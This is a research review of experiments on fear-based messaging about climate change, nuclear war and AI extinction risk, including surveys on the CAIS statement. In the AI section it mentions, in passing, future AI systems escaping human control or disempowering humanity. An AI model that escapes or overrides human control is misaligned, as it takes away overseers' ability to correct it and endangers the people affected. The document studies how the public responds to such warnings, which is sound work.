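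Another possible explanation is the one Weber raised about farmers, that people who have taken one step feel they have done their part. But in every group, people who supported climate policies more also planted more trees, as did people who were willing to share. That would be surprising if clicking "support" used up people's willingness to work, though it may only show that some people are keener than others on everything to do with the climate.

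The effect of fear depends so much on the outcome measured that four teams, each measuring a different one, could have published conflicting papers. A team that measured only sharing would have reported that fear works better than anything else, while one that measured only tree planting would have found that it demoralizes people. This may explain much of the older dispute over dire messages.

The effects in the table are also hard to compare directly, because sharing is measured as the percentage of people who say yes and policy support as an average rating. If about half of people say yes to begin with, a rise of 12 percentage points is a d of roughly 0.3. If ratings of the nine policies had a standard deviation of 20 points, a rise of 2.6 points would be a d of 0.13. On those assumptions, the best effect on sharing was a little over twice the best effect on policy support, although the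 raw figure was almost five times as large.

For a campaign that wants a law, policy support is the outcome closest to its goal, and a dire message would be a poor choice. Sharing is a better guide for a campaign that needs to reach people cheaply, provided that the material people share helps. The tree task measures private effort on a charitable project, and none of the four outcomes measures political mobilisation.

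Effects also differed between countries. According to the university's figures, writing to a child of the future raised policy support by 10% in the United States and Brazil and by 8% in Ghana, but lowered it by 3% in Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Some of this variation must be chance, since many national samples had only about 500 people split into 12 groups. The American samples totalled nearly 8,000 people, so the American figure is more reliable than most.

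### Letters from 2050

Writing a letter takes time and willingness, so it is awkward to use in a mass campaign. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested whether people would respond the same way to receiving a letter as to writing one. Their final sample was 1,654 American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under.

Every parent read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. A comparison group read a formal report. A second group read letters that GPT-4, an AI model, wrote in the voice of an unknown person living in 2050. A third group read letters that GPT-4 wrote in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age, gender and location.

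Compared with the report, the letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points when they came from a stranger and by 0.54 when they came from the parent's child. Policy support hardly changed. On a seven-point scale, the stranger's letters changed it by −0.01 (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and the child's by −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14). The share of parents who chose to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity was 3 or 4 percentage points higher among those who read letters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

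Writing to the future had an average worldwide effect of 2.6 points out of 100. That is equivalent to about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, near the upper end of both these intervals. The 10% increase among Americans would be equivalent to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points, far above both. Reading these letters almost certainly had a smaller effect, compared with a factual report, than writing one had on Americans, compared with a page of Dickens.

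Part of the gap comes from those different comparisons. The factual report may have persuaded people too, so the letters may have had to outperform a message that already worked. The samples also became less comparable. Before collecting data, Powdthavee and colleagues had planned to keep only parents who read about both futures. That left 659 parents in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. Parents with the patience to finish two letters may differ from those who finished a report, so the groups were no longer strictly random.

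There are also good reasons to think that writing persuades people in a way that reading does not. A parent who writes to a child in 2055 chooses the arguments she finds convincing, and nobody else is visibly trying to persuade her. Democrats in Albertson and Gadarian's immigration studies likewise responded to their own worries but not to frightening advertisements. The writer also has to say what she has done about the climate, and if she has done little, supporting a carbon tax is an easy way to improve her answer.

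The tournament fits this explanation. Four interventions stood out for raising policy support among people who already believed in climate change to some degree, and three of them involved writing. The dire message involved only reading. Powdthavee and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Syropoulos and colleagues in which writing to one's future child increased donations. But nobody in these studies randomly assigned people to either write or read the same message, so the explanation remains a guess.

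Parents who read the AI letters rated the better future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 points for the child's. The vivid account of success may have sounded too good to be true, or the vivid failure beside it may have seemed more realistic. Either way, the letters seem to have weakened parents' belief that the remedy could be achieved, which could have cancelled out the benefit of greater empathy. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so the result is only a lead for further work.

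Parents who read the letters reported no more fear than other parents. More fearful parents supported the policies more, by about a quarter of a point for each point of fear on a five-point scale, but this is only a correlation.

### Donations and advocacy in 2026

Two further experiments on Americans appeared in 2026. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, first repeated earlier work on three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that they persuade people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 people. The journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data, so it could not reject the paper for disappointing results.

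Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. None increased donations to environmental groups. Willer, who had helped popularize the idea that dire messages backfire, was one of the researchers. In the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*, he advised campaigners to be realistic about the "modest effects" of a single short message.

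Marketing research can give more encouraging results. CleanTechnica (2026), a trade news site, reports on six years of message testing that found climate messages too extreme and too global, among other faults. In a test of 11 messages, those about direct personal harm, such as damage to finances or health, did nearly twice as well as those about jobs and innovation. The best ones moved right-leaning audiences by 12 percentage points. That is three times the largest effect in the academic study, but a news summary is weak evidence for it. The test also compared personal harms with economic benefits, so it suggests that warnings can do better than good news but does not show that near harms do better than distant ones.

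The other experiment, reported in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. Its outcomes were much closer to mobilisation, and included joining a climate advocacy group, committing to attend events and demonstrations, and taking political or financial action. One intervention was a warning that climate change is the biggest threat to global health this century. The most consistently effective one told people about successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for climate spending in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, and told them that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

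That is a large effect for a brief message, and the message appealed to collective efficacy rather than fear. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that it also led Republicans to take financial actions, including donations, which none of the most-cited messages had increased in the other study. However, the most effective message combined two ideas and also asked people to write about their own experiences, so Goldwert and colleagues cannot say which part caused the effect. Many of their outcomes were also promises, and a person who commits to attending a demonstration in an online survey may not go.

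## Nuclear war: warnings of a catastrophe that had not happened

People who warn of a nuclear war between great powers have never had an example to point to, whereas climate campaigners can point to floods and fires that have already happened. The closest example is the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Since then, scientists and film-makers have tried to make people imagine the same destruction in places they know. If vivid depictions can substitute for experience, these efforts should have changed how people felt about nuclear war, and perhaps what they wanted governments to do about it.

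### The atomic scientists' campaign

Within weeks of Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb began campaigning for an international authority to control atomic energy. They argued that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no defence against it. Some openly tried to scare people. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, called his January 1946 article in the magazine *Collier's* "I'm a Frightened Man" and told readers that he wanted to frighten them as well.

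Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, thought pictures of a Japanese city seemed remote to Americans. In *One World or None*, the scientists' 1946 collection of essays, he therefore described a similar bomb exploding over Manhattan. Weber suggested much the same technique for climate change sixty years later.

The scientists offered a remedy along with the threat, as Witte's model would recommend. But it required the agreement of the Soviet Union, which rejected the American plan for international control. By 1947 the talks at the United Nations were making no progress. That year David Lilienthal, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained about people "scaring the daylights out of everyone", according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012).

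The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the fear of atomic attack outlasted the remedy the scientists had proposed, and left people ready to listen when officials told them that the answer was civil defence and a larger American arsenal. Albertson and Gadarian's account of anxiety would predict this, since frightened people look for protection and may accept whichever kind is offered. But it is hard to know how much the scientists contributed, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began the next year, and either event could have led to rearmament without the warnings in *Collier's*.

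The campaign may also have frightened people less than both its leaders and its critics believed. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. She notes that psychologists at first tried to calm the public's fears of the bomb, but lost interest when people turned out to be less concerned than expected. Most people also had not accepted the scientists' claim that there was no defence. In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans thought the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage.

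Events probably affected people's expectations of war more than warnings did. Between 1944 and the late 1970s, pollsters asked Americans about 200 times whether they expected another world war. Mueller found in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* that the answers rose and fell with measures of Cold War activity.

### A nuclear attack on Kansas

On 20 November 1983, the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. Estimates of its audience range from 80 to 100 million people. The main characters are a suburban doctor and a farming family preparing for their daughter's wedding. Missiles hit the area about halfway through. The daughter gets radiation sickness, squatters kill her father, and the film ends with the dying doctor weeping in the ruins of his house.

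ABC had avoided scenes in the president's bunker because it wanted the film to show ordinary Americans what would happen to them. The film made an unprecedented catastrophe concrete by giving it victims and places, but it offered no remedy. No character expresses a political opinion, and the makers cut a reference to the American missiles about to arrive in West Germany.

The obvious remedy at the time was a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop building up their arsenals. Groups campaigning for a freeze treated the broadcast as free publicity. Overpeck describes how they organized viewing parties, trained local members to give interviews and set up telephone lines. One group wanted to advertise its number, but ABC refused to run the advertisement during the film or for the next 48 hours. Conservatives were just as sure that the film would work, and complained that it would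 panic viewers into supporting disarmament.

### What changed after the broadcast

Researchers could not randomly assign Americans to watch *The Day After*, and people who chose to watch may have differed from those who did not. They therefore surveyed viewers and non-viewers before and after the broadcast and compared how the two groups changed. If both groups changed equally, watching the film probably made little difference, but the publicity around it may have affected everyone. Other news could have done the same, such as the Soviet walkout from the Geneva missile talks three days after the broadcast, which gave people a separate reason to think about nuclear war.

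The film or its publicity made people think more about nuclear war. Fiske reports that several studies found this among both viewers and non-viewers, and that the effect faded after several weeks. In one study she reviewed, by Feldman and Sigelman, the increase was larger among less educated viewers, who were also more likely to say that the film had worried them. People who had read newspaper articles about nuclear war or discussed it with others also thought about it more.

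The film led viewers to expect the aftermath of a nuclear war to have fewer survivors, less food, worse medical care and a smaller chance of rebuilding the country. This was a success for vivid depiction, because the film was about these things and viewers had never experienced any of them.

Fiske found that the broadcast had no measurable effect on people's views of arms control or defence spending, or on their trust in the government's handling of war and peace. She cites fourteen reports for the finding on policy. Most were conference papers or unpublished manuscripts and two were press articles, so many had not been peer reviewed. But they used different questions and samples, and surveyed people anywhere from minutes to months after the broadcast, so they are unlikely to have all missed a large effect.

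The studies could have missed a small change in opinion, because about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze. A message with an effect size of d = 0.08 would raise that only to about 79%, too little for most surveys to detect. The studies are therefore better evidence against a large change in opinion than against the small changes that political messages normally produce.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, carried out random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not shift, but Ronald Reagan unexpectedly benefited from a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the rise in support that leaders often get in a crisis. Because both surveys took place on one evening, other news is unlikely to explain the change, though the design can't show whether the effect lasted.

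George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said it showed why the United States had a policy of deterrence. Freeze campaigners had expected the film to win them supporters. But it showed only that nuclear war would be terrible, which Reagan's supporters could accept without changing their minds about how to prevent it.

### Intentions and telephone calls

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found more evidence that the film had an effect than the opinion polls did. The study surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking about feelings and plans as well as opinions. After the broadcast, people were more likely to say they intended to do something to oppose nuclear war, and the increase was larger among those who had watched the film. This suggests that the film itself had some effect, since non-viewers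 were exposed to the same publicity and news.

The same people also became less confident that they could personally make a difference. They felt more passive about nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one and were less keen to. This mixture is hard to reconcile with Witte's model, in which people who lose confidence in the remedy should turn to managing their fear. One explanation is that people can say they intend to act without having to do anything. Another, which Fiske's review suggests, is that thinking about an issue makes people readier to act on views they already hold, even if they doubt that acting will help.

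Fiske reports that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy or on how likely they thought nuclear war was, while Schofield and Pavelchak found effects on both. She was summarizing many studies and they were reporting one, so the safest conclusion is that any loss in people's sense of efficacy was not consistent across studies.

Few people seem to have acted on their intentions. The White House switchboard took a day to count its calls, but ABC received only about 1,000, or one for every 80,000 to 100,000 viewers. Some people called antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. The hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. Crossen and colleagues tracked messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilized a new movement against nuclear weapons.

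### The effect on Reagan

A film can also affect policy by influencing a few powerful people, which public surveys would not detect. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed", but Overpeck found no immediate change in Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and he ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against Soviet missiles, because he thought it offered the best hope of preventing a war.

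In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated the same class of missiles. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement. Reagan's account strongly suggests that the film upset him, but it is weak evidence that the treaty would not have happened without it. If the film did influence his decisions in 1983, it pushed him towards a missile shield instead of the freeze that campaigners wanted.

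### Why people did so little

The inaction extended beyond the film's audience. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and a national poll found that about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske notes that these people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most of them seldom worried about it, and very few wrote to a politician, joined an organization or even signed a petition.

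Some psychiatrists and psychologists thought that people must be suppressing an unbearable fear, a reaction the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing. Fiske was sceptical, and warned that researchers who spent their working lives on nuclear war could easily assume that everyone else shared their distress. Her simpler explanation was that most people did not believe they could affect the risk of war. They may well have been right, and if so, it was reasonable for them to get on with their lives.

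Her comparison of activists with other people supports this. Antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger opinions than the average American, who also favoured a freeze. They differed much more in how often they thought about nuclear war and how strongly they believed that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought they could do something, but only to survive a nuclear war, which they believed nobody could prevent.

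Activism could itself produce these differences, since people who attend freeze meetings will think about nuclear war more and will meet others who are confident of success. Still, the pattern matches the recent climate experiments, in which stories of successful campaigns increased advocacy more than warnings did. Fiske likewise advised campaigners to combine frightening messages with steps that people could take and would expect to work.

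Even the 77% who supported a freeze may not have had much faith in it. According to Overpeck, polls in 1982 found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, and that about as many suspected the Soviet Union would not honour it. Many people must therefore have supported a freeze while doubting that it would work, which gave them little reason to campaign for it.

### Whether nuclear war was an abstract threat

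*The Day After*, a film about nuclear annihilation, has become a precedent in arguments about warnings of AI catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about everyday harms from AI instead of extinction, so it has to explain why the film seems to have succeeded. A footnote answers that nuclear war was not an abstract threat in 1983. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people in Europe and Asia had lived through the bombing of their cities.

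The success they try to explain was smaller than they suggest. They write that the film affected both public opinion and policy but cite no evidence for this in the footnote. Elsewhere they cite Schofield and Pavelchak's study as evidence that the film raised salience and mobilized the public. The study supports the claim about salience, but it measured intentions to act, not action, and other researchers who looked for mobilization found little. If nuclear war was concrete to viewers, the film shows that a vivid warning about a concrete threat can leave policy views almost unchanged.

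When the Pittsburgh researchers asked people to describe nuclear war, the answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete content. People mentioned ruined buildings more than injured people, while survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. One respondent said, "Death. Destruction. Chaos. Survival. Hiroshima." This respondent knew that Hiroshima had happened, but used it as one more general word for disaster. Morrison seems to have been right in 1946 that knowing about a bombed city abroad does not make people picture their own city in ruins.

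Trippenbach and colleagues' point about memories of the war applies better to Europe and Asia than to the United States, where researchers did most of the surveys on the film. No American city had suffered that kind of bombing, and most Americans in 1983 were too young to remember the war.

In 1970, Granberg and Faye measured the effects of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, an earlier film about the real bombings. It made people more anxious and less willing to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their policy preferences. The results were very similar to those for *The Day After*, although that film showed an imaginary event. This suggests that the lack of a precedent was not what stopped *The Day After* from changing opinion.

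Memory might still help explain why so many Americans supported a freeze before they saw the film. People who had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima may have needed no further persuading. If so, campaigners warning about a danger with no such pictures would be at a disadvantage. Trippenbach and colleagues would then be right about this difference, even though they overrate the film.

But memory does not explain the timing of public concern. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes several cycles of activism and passivity, with an especially passive period from 1963 to the late 1970s. More people remembered the Second World War then than in 1983, and the superpowers kept building weapons, yet the public paid less attention. Concern revived when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Powell's master's thesis finds that expectations of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, a year before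 *The Day After*. By 2016, nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns, according to the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016). Fading memories could account for that decline, but so could the end of the Cold War.

Newer research has done little to settle the matter. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Only 22% used representative samples of the general population, and only four studies were preregistered. Researchers have recently focused mostly on when people would approve of using nuclear weapons or which nuclear policies they support, while most research on worry dates from the end of the Cold War. Researchers could now randomly assign people to see a film of a real bombing, a film of an imaginary one or a plain description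 of the same damage, then measure their policy support and whether they wrote to a representative.

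## Whether extinction warnings change views on AI and its regulation

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

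The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI did not explain how AI might kill everyone or what anyone should do to prevent it. Its signatories also had no past example to point to, as people who warned of nuclear war had with Hiroshima. If people ignore threats that are abstract and come without a remedy, a warning like this should have very little effect. Campaigners and critics have argued about such warnings ever since, mostly without evidence of how the public responds to them.

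### The case for plain warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book about superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares, the institute's president, urges people, including those who work in AI policy, to "say what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often". He thinks listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to see the danger as obvious and serious if the speaker does. He also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that the public would react badly.

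ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the most promising way to get one is to explain the danger to the public and to government decision-makers. To reach more people, the group pays popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The warning can therefore reach a large audience, but view counts don't measure whether viewers believe it.

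Some people who share the worry disagree with this approach, including Trippenbach and colleagues, who prefer to warn of everyday harms.

### The distraction critique

A few weeks after the CAIS statement, *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It dismissed warnings of extinction as "fearmongering narratives" and claimed that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

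Hanna and Bender (2024) similarly argue in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* that the real threat comes from existing dangers such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In a later book, which Horgan summarizes in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they describe talk of doom as a clever kind of hype that implies AI has extraordinary powers and the public must trust the companies that make it to keep everyone safe. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

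In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to *Nature* on behalf of those giving the warnings. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously. About one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident, and he suggests that a risk to the whole species should be no higher. To dismiss the subject, a critic would therefore need to be extremely confident that AI will not cause extinction. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

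Critics of extinction warnings claim that hearing about extinction draws attention away from present harms and weakens the case for regulation. Researchers can test these causal claims on the public, though surveys cannot settle whether people ought to worry about extinction.

### Reading headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

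Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines for the study, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

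Hoes and Gilardi asked people how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact each would have. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with no headlines. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered, since with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. A result is conventionally significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

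| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
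| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading five headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the effect was a little over d = 0.2. This is slightly below the average for fear appeals about health, but quite large given how little people read and how abstract the threat is.

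Only the May result on impact supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because harms such as deepfakes seem less serious compared with extinction. But the June experiment was larger and found no such drop. Its implied 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as May's. The experiments did differ, since the May one included Britons and asked each person to rate only one present harm instead of several. Even so, the May drop was most likely a chance result or one that occurs only in some settings. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too, perhaps because they made people warier of AI in general.

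People in every group worried more about present harms than about extinction. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was less capable of causing it than of causing bias, misinformation or job losses, and thought it was less likely to happen. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This could mean that abstract dangers provoke little emotion, but people may simply have judged extinction less probable than job losses, as most experts would.

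These experiments provide less evidence about regulation. In May, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance and policies, and they asked some participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article focuses on distraction and gives no results for these questions in its main text. It therefore shows that extinction headlines change beliefs about the risk, but not whether they change support for policy.

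Critics can also reply that their main worry was always what parliaments and newspapers attend to, rather than what survey respondents think. Parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so discussion of extinction could crowd out discussion of wrongful arrests in both, even if every citizen still cared about the arrests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

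The institutional version of the critique needs its own evidence, though, and its supporters have mostly assumed the causal steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation than the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment. ChatGPT's success could have caused the investment, which could then have made people more worried about extinction.

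### Fearful and hopeful articles

The most direct evidence on regulation comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Its author, Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article described only the risks. The hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

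The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fear article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible than the hope article, and Johanna's analysis suggests that this partly offset the effect of the fear it aroused.

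She then asked whether people would support a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves drugs and medical devices in the United States. All three articles raised support above the control group's. The hope article raised it most, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.23 between two articles. It could therefore have missed a moderate difference.

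Readers of the articles became more willing to have a federal agency supervise AI. This result counts against the claim that talk of AI catastrophe weakens the case for regulation.

The fear article offered no remedy, but the survey question did, because it described an agency that would work like a drug regulator, and most Americans already have some idea of what drug regulators do. The result therefore need not contradict the theory that fear persuades only when people are offered a remedy. The hope article seems to have raised support partly by convincing readers that regulation would be effective, which is the kind of efficacy that mattered most in health research. People who felt more fear also supported the agency more, whichever article they had read.

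The pattern was different for a six-month pause on some AI development, where the fear article raised support the most. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the pause, while people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. That makes sense, since learning that researchers are making progress on safety gives people less reason to want a pause. Campaigners for a pause might therefore need a different article from campaigners for a regulator, even though both are warning about the same danger. Women and older people were also more likely to support the pause.

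Johanna found smaller effects on what people planned to do. People who read the fear article or the hope article were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Viewers of *The Day After* also said they intended to act, but few seem to have done so.

She advises readers to treat her results with caution. This was her first study of the kind, and she had one summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing a statistical analysis. A reader of her summary also pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion. The hope article contained different facts from the fear article, so its readers may have responded to the facts rather than the hope. Because she did not randomly assign the emotions themselves, the links between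 feelings and policy views are correlations.

The finding least affected by these problems is that people who read any of the three articles supported a regulator more than people in the control group did. It rests on random assignment and does not depend on why the articles worked. The ranking of the three articles is much less certain.

### Arguments, with and without replies

Newspaper readers rarely see a warning about AI without also seeing someone dismiss it. AI Impacts, a research group, found the effect of this pairing almost by accident. In four informal polls, it asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". It then showed each person one argument for the danger and asked again.

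In the first poll, a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who became less worried still said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments and asked about 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

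AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, and it calls its own work small and scrappy, so its figures cannot show exactly how much a reply weakens a warning. But they suggest that a short written argument changes few people's minds, and that a reply printed beside it could be enough to reverse the effect. Laboratories and survey firms that test warnings without replies may be measuring an effect that campaigners will seldom get.

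The polls also cast doubt on people's ratings of how persuasive a message is. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument that AI threatens humanity, but, as expected, it did poorly at raising their estimates of the danger.

Results can depend heavily on how opinion change is measured. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. These people were judging their own change of mind, immediately after reading material whose purpose was obvious. AI Impacts instead measured estimates before and after an argument, and most did not change.

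The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven at raising people's estimates of the risk. This matters for the CAIS statement, which draws its force from its signatories. The argument may have failed because it included experts' estimate of around 5%, which was lower than the respondents' own median of 11% and average of 24% beforehand. Many of them would have learned that the experts were less worried than they were. Campaigners who cite the 5% figure to show that the danger is real might be reassuring part of their audience.

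### A talk at Harvard

Soares tried his own advice on an audience at Harvard in March 2026, when he spoke about his book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how the audience's views changed.

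About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

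The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of this change the event caused. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The two men who ran the event also wrote the paper about it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and started out far more worried than the researchers in a 2023 survey, whose median estimate for a similar question was 5%.

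The differences within the audience are more informative. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and 2 lowered theirs. These groups are tiny, but across the whole sample, people with more exposure to the subject changed their estimates less, even though they had started with similar ones. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard the warnings before, in which case a plain warning has most of its effect the first time someone hears it.

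Neither survey asked about a law. The closest question was whether people agreed with the CAIS statement. Agreement rose from 93% before the event to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The event seems to have strengthened the views of people who already agreed. It is hard to tell whether it could persuade people who disagreed, because so few of them came.

### Why people reject the statement

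Most Americans polled in 2023 agreed with the CAIS statement. The research organization Rethink Priorities found 59% in favour and 26% against, and a YouGov poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute found 70% in favour. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Many comments fit more than one category.

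| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

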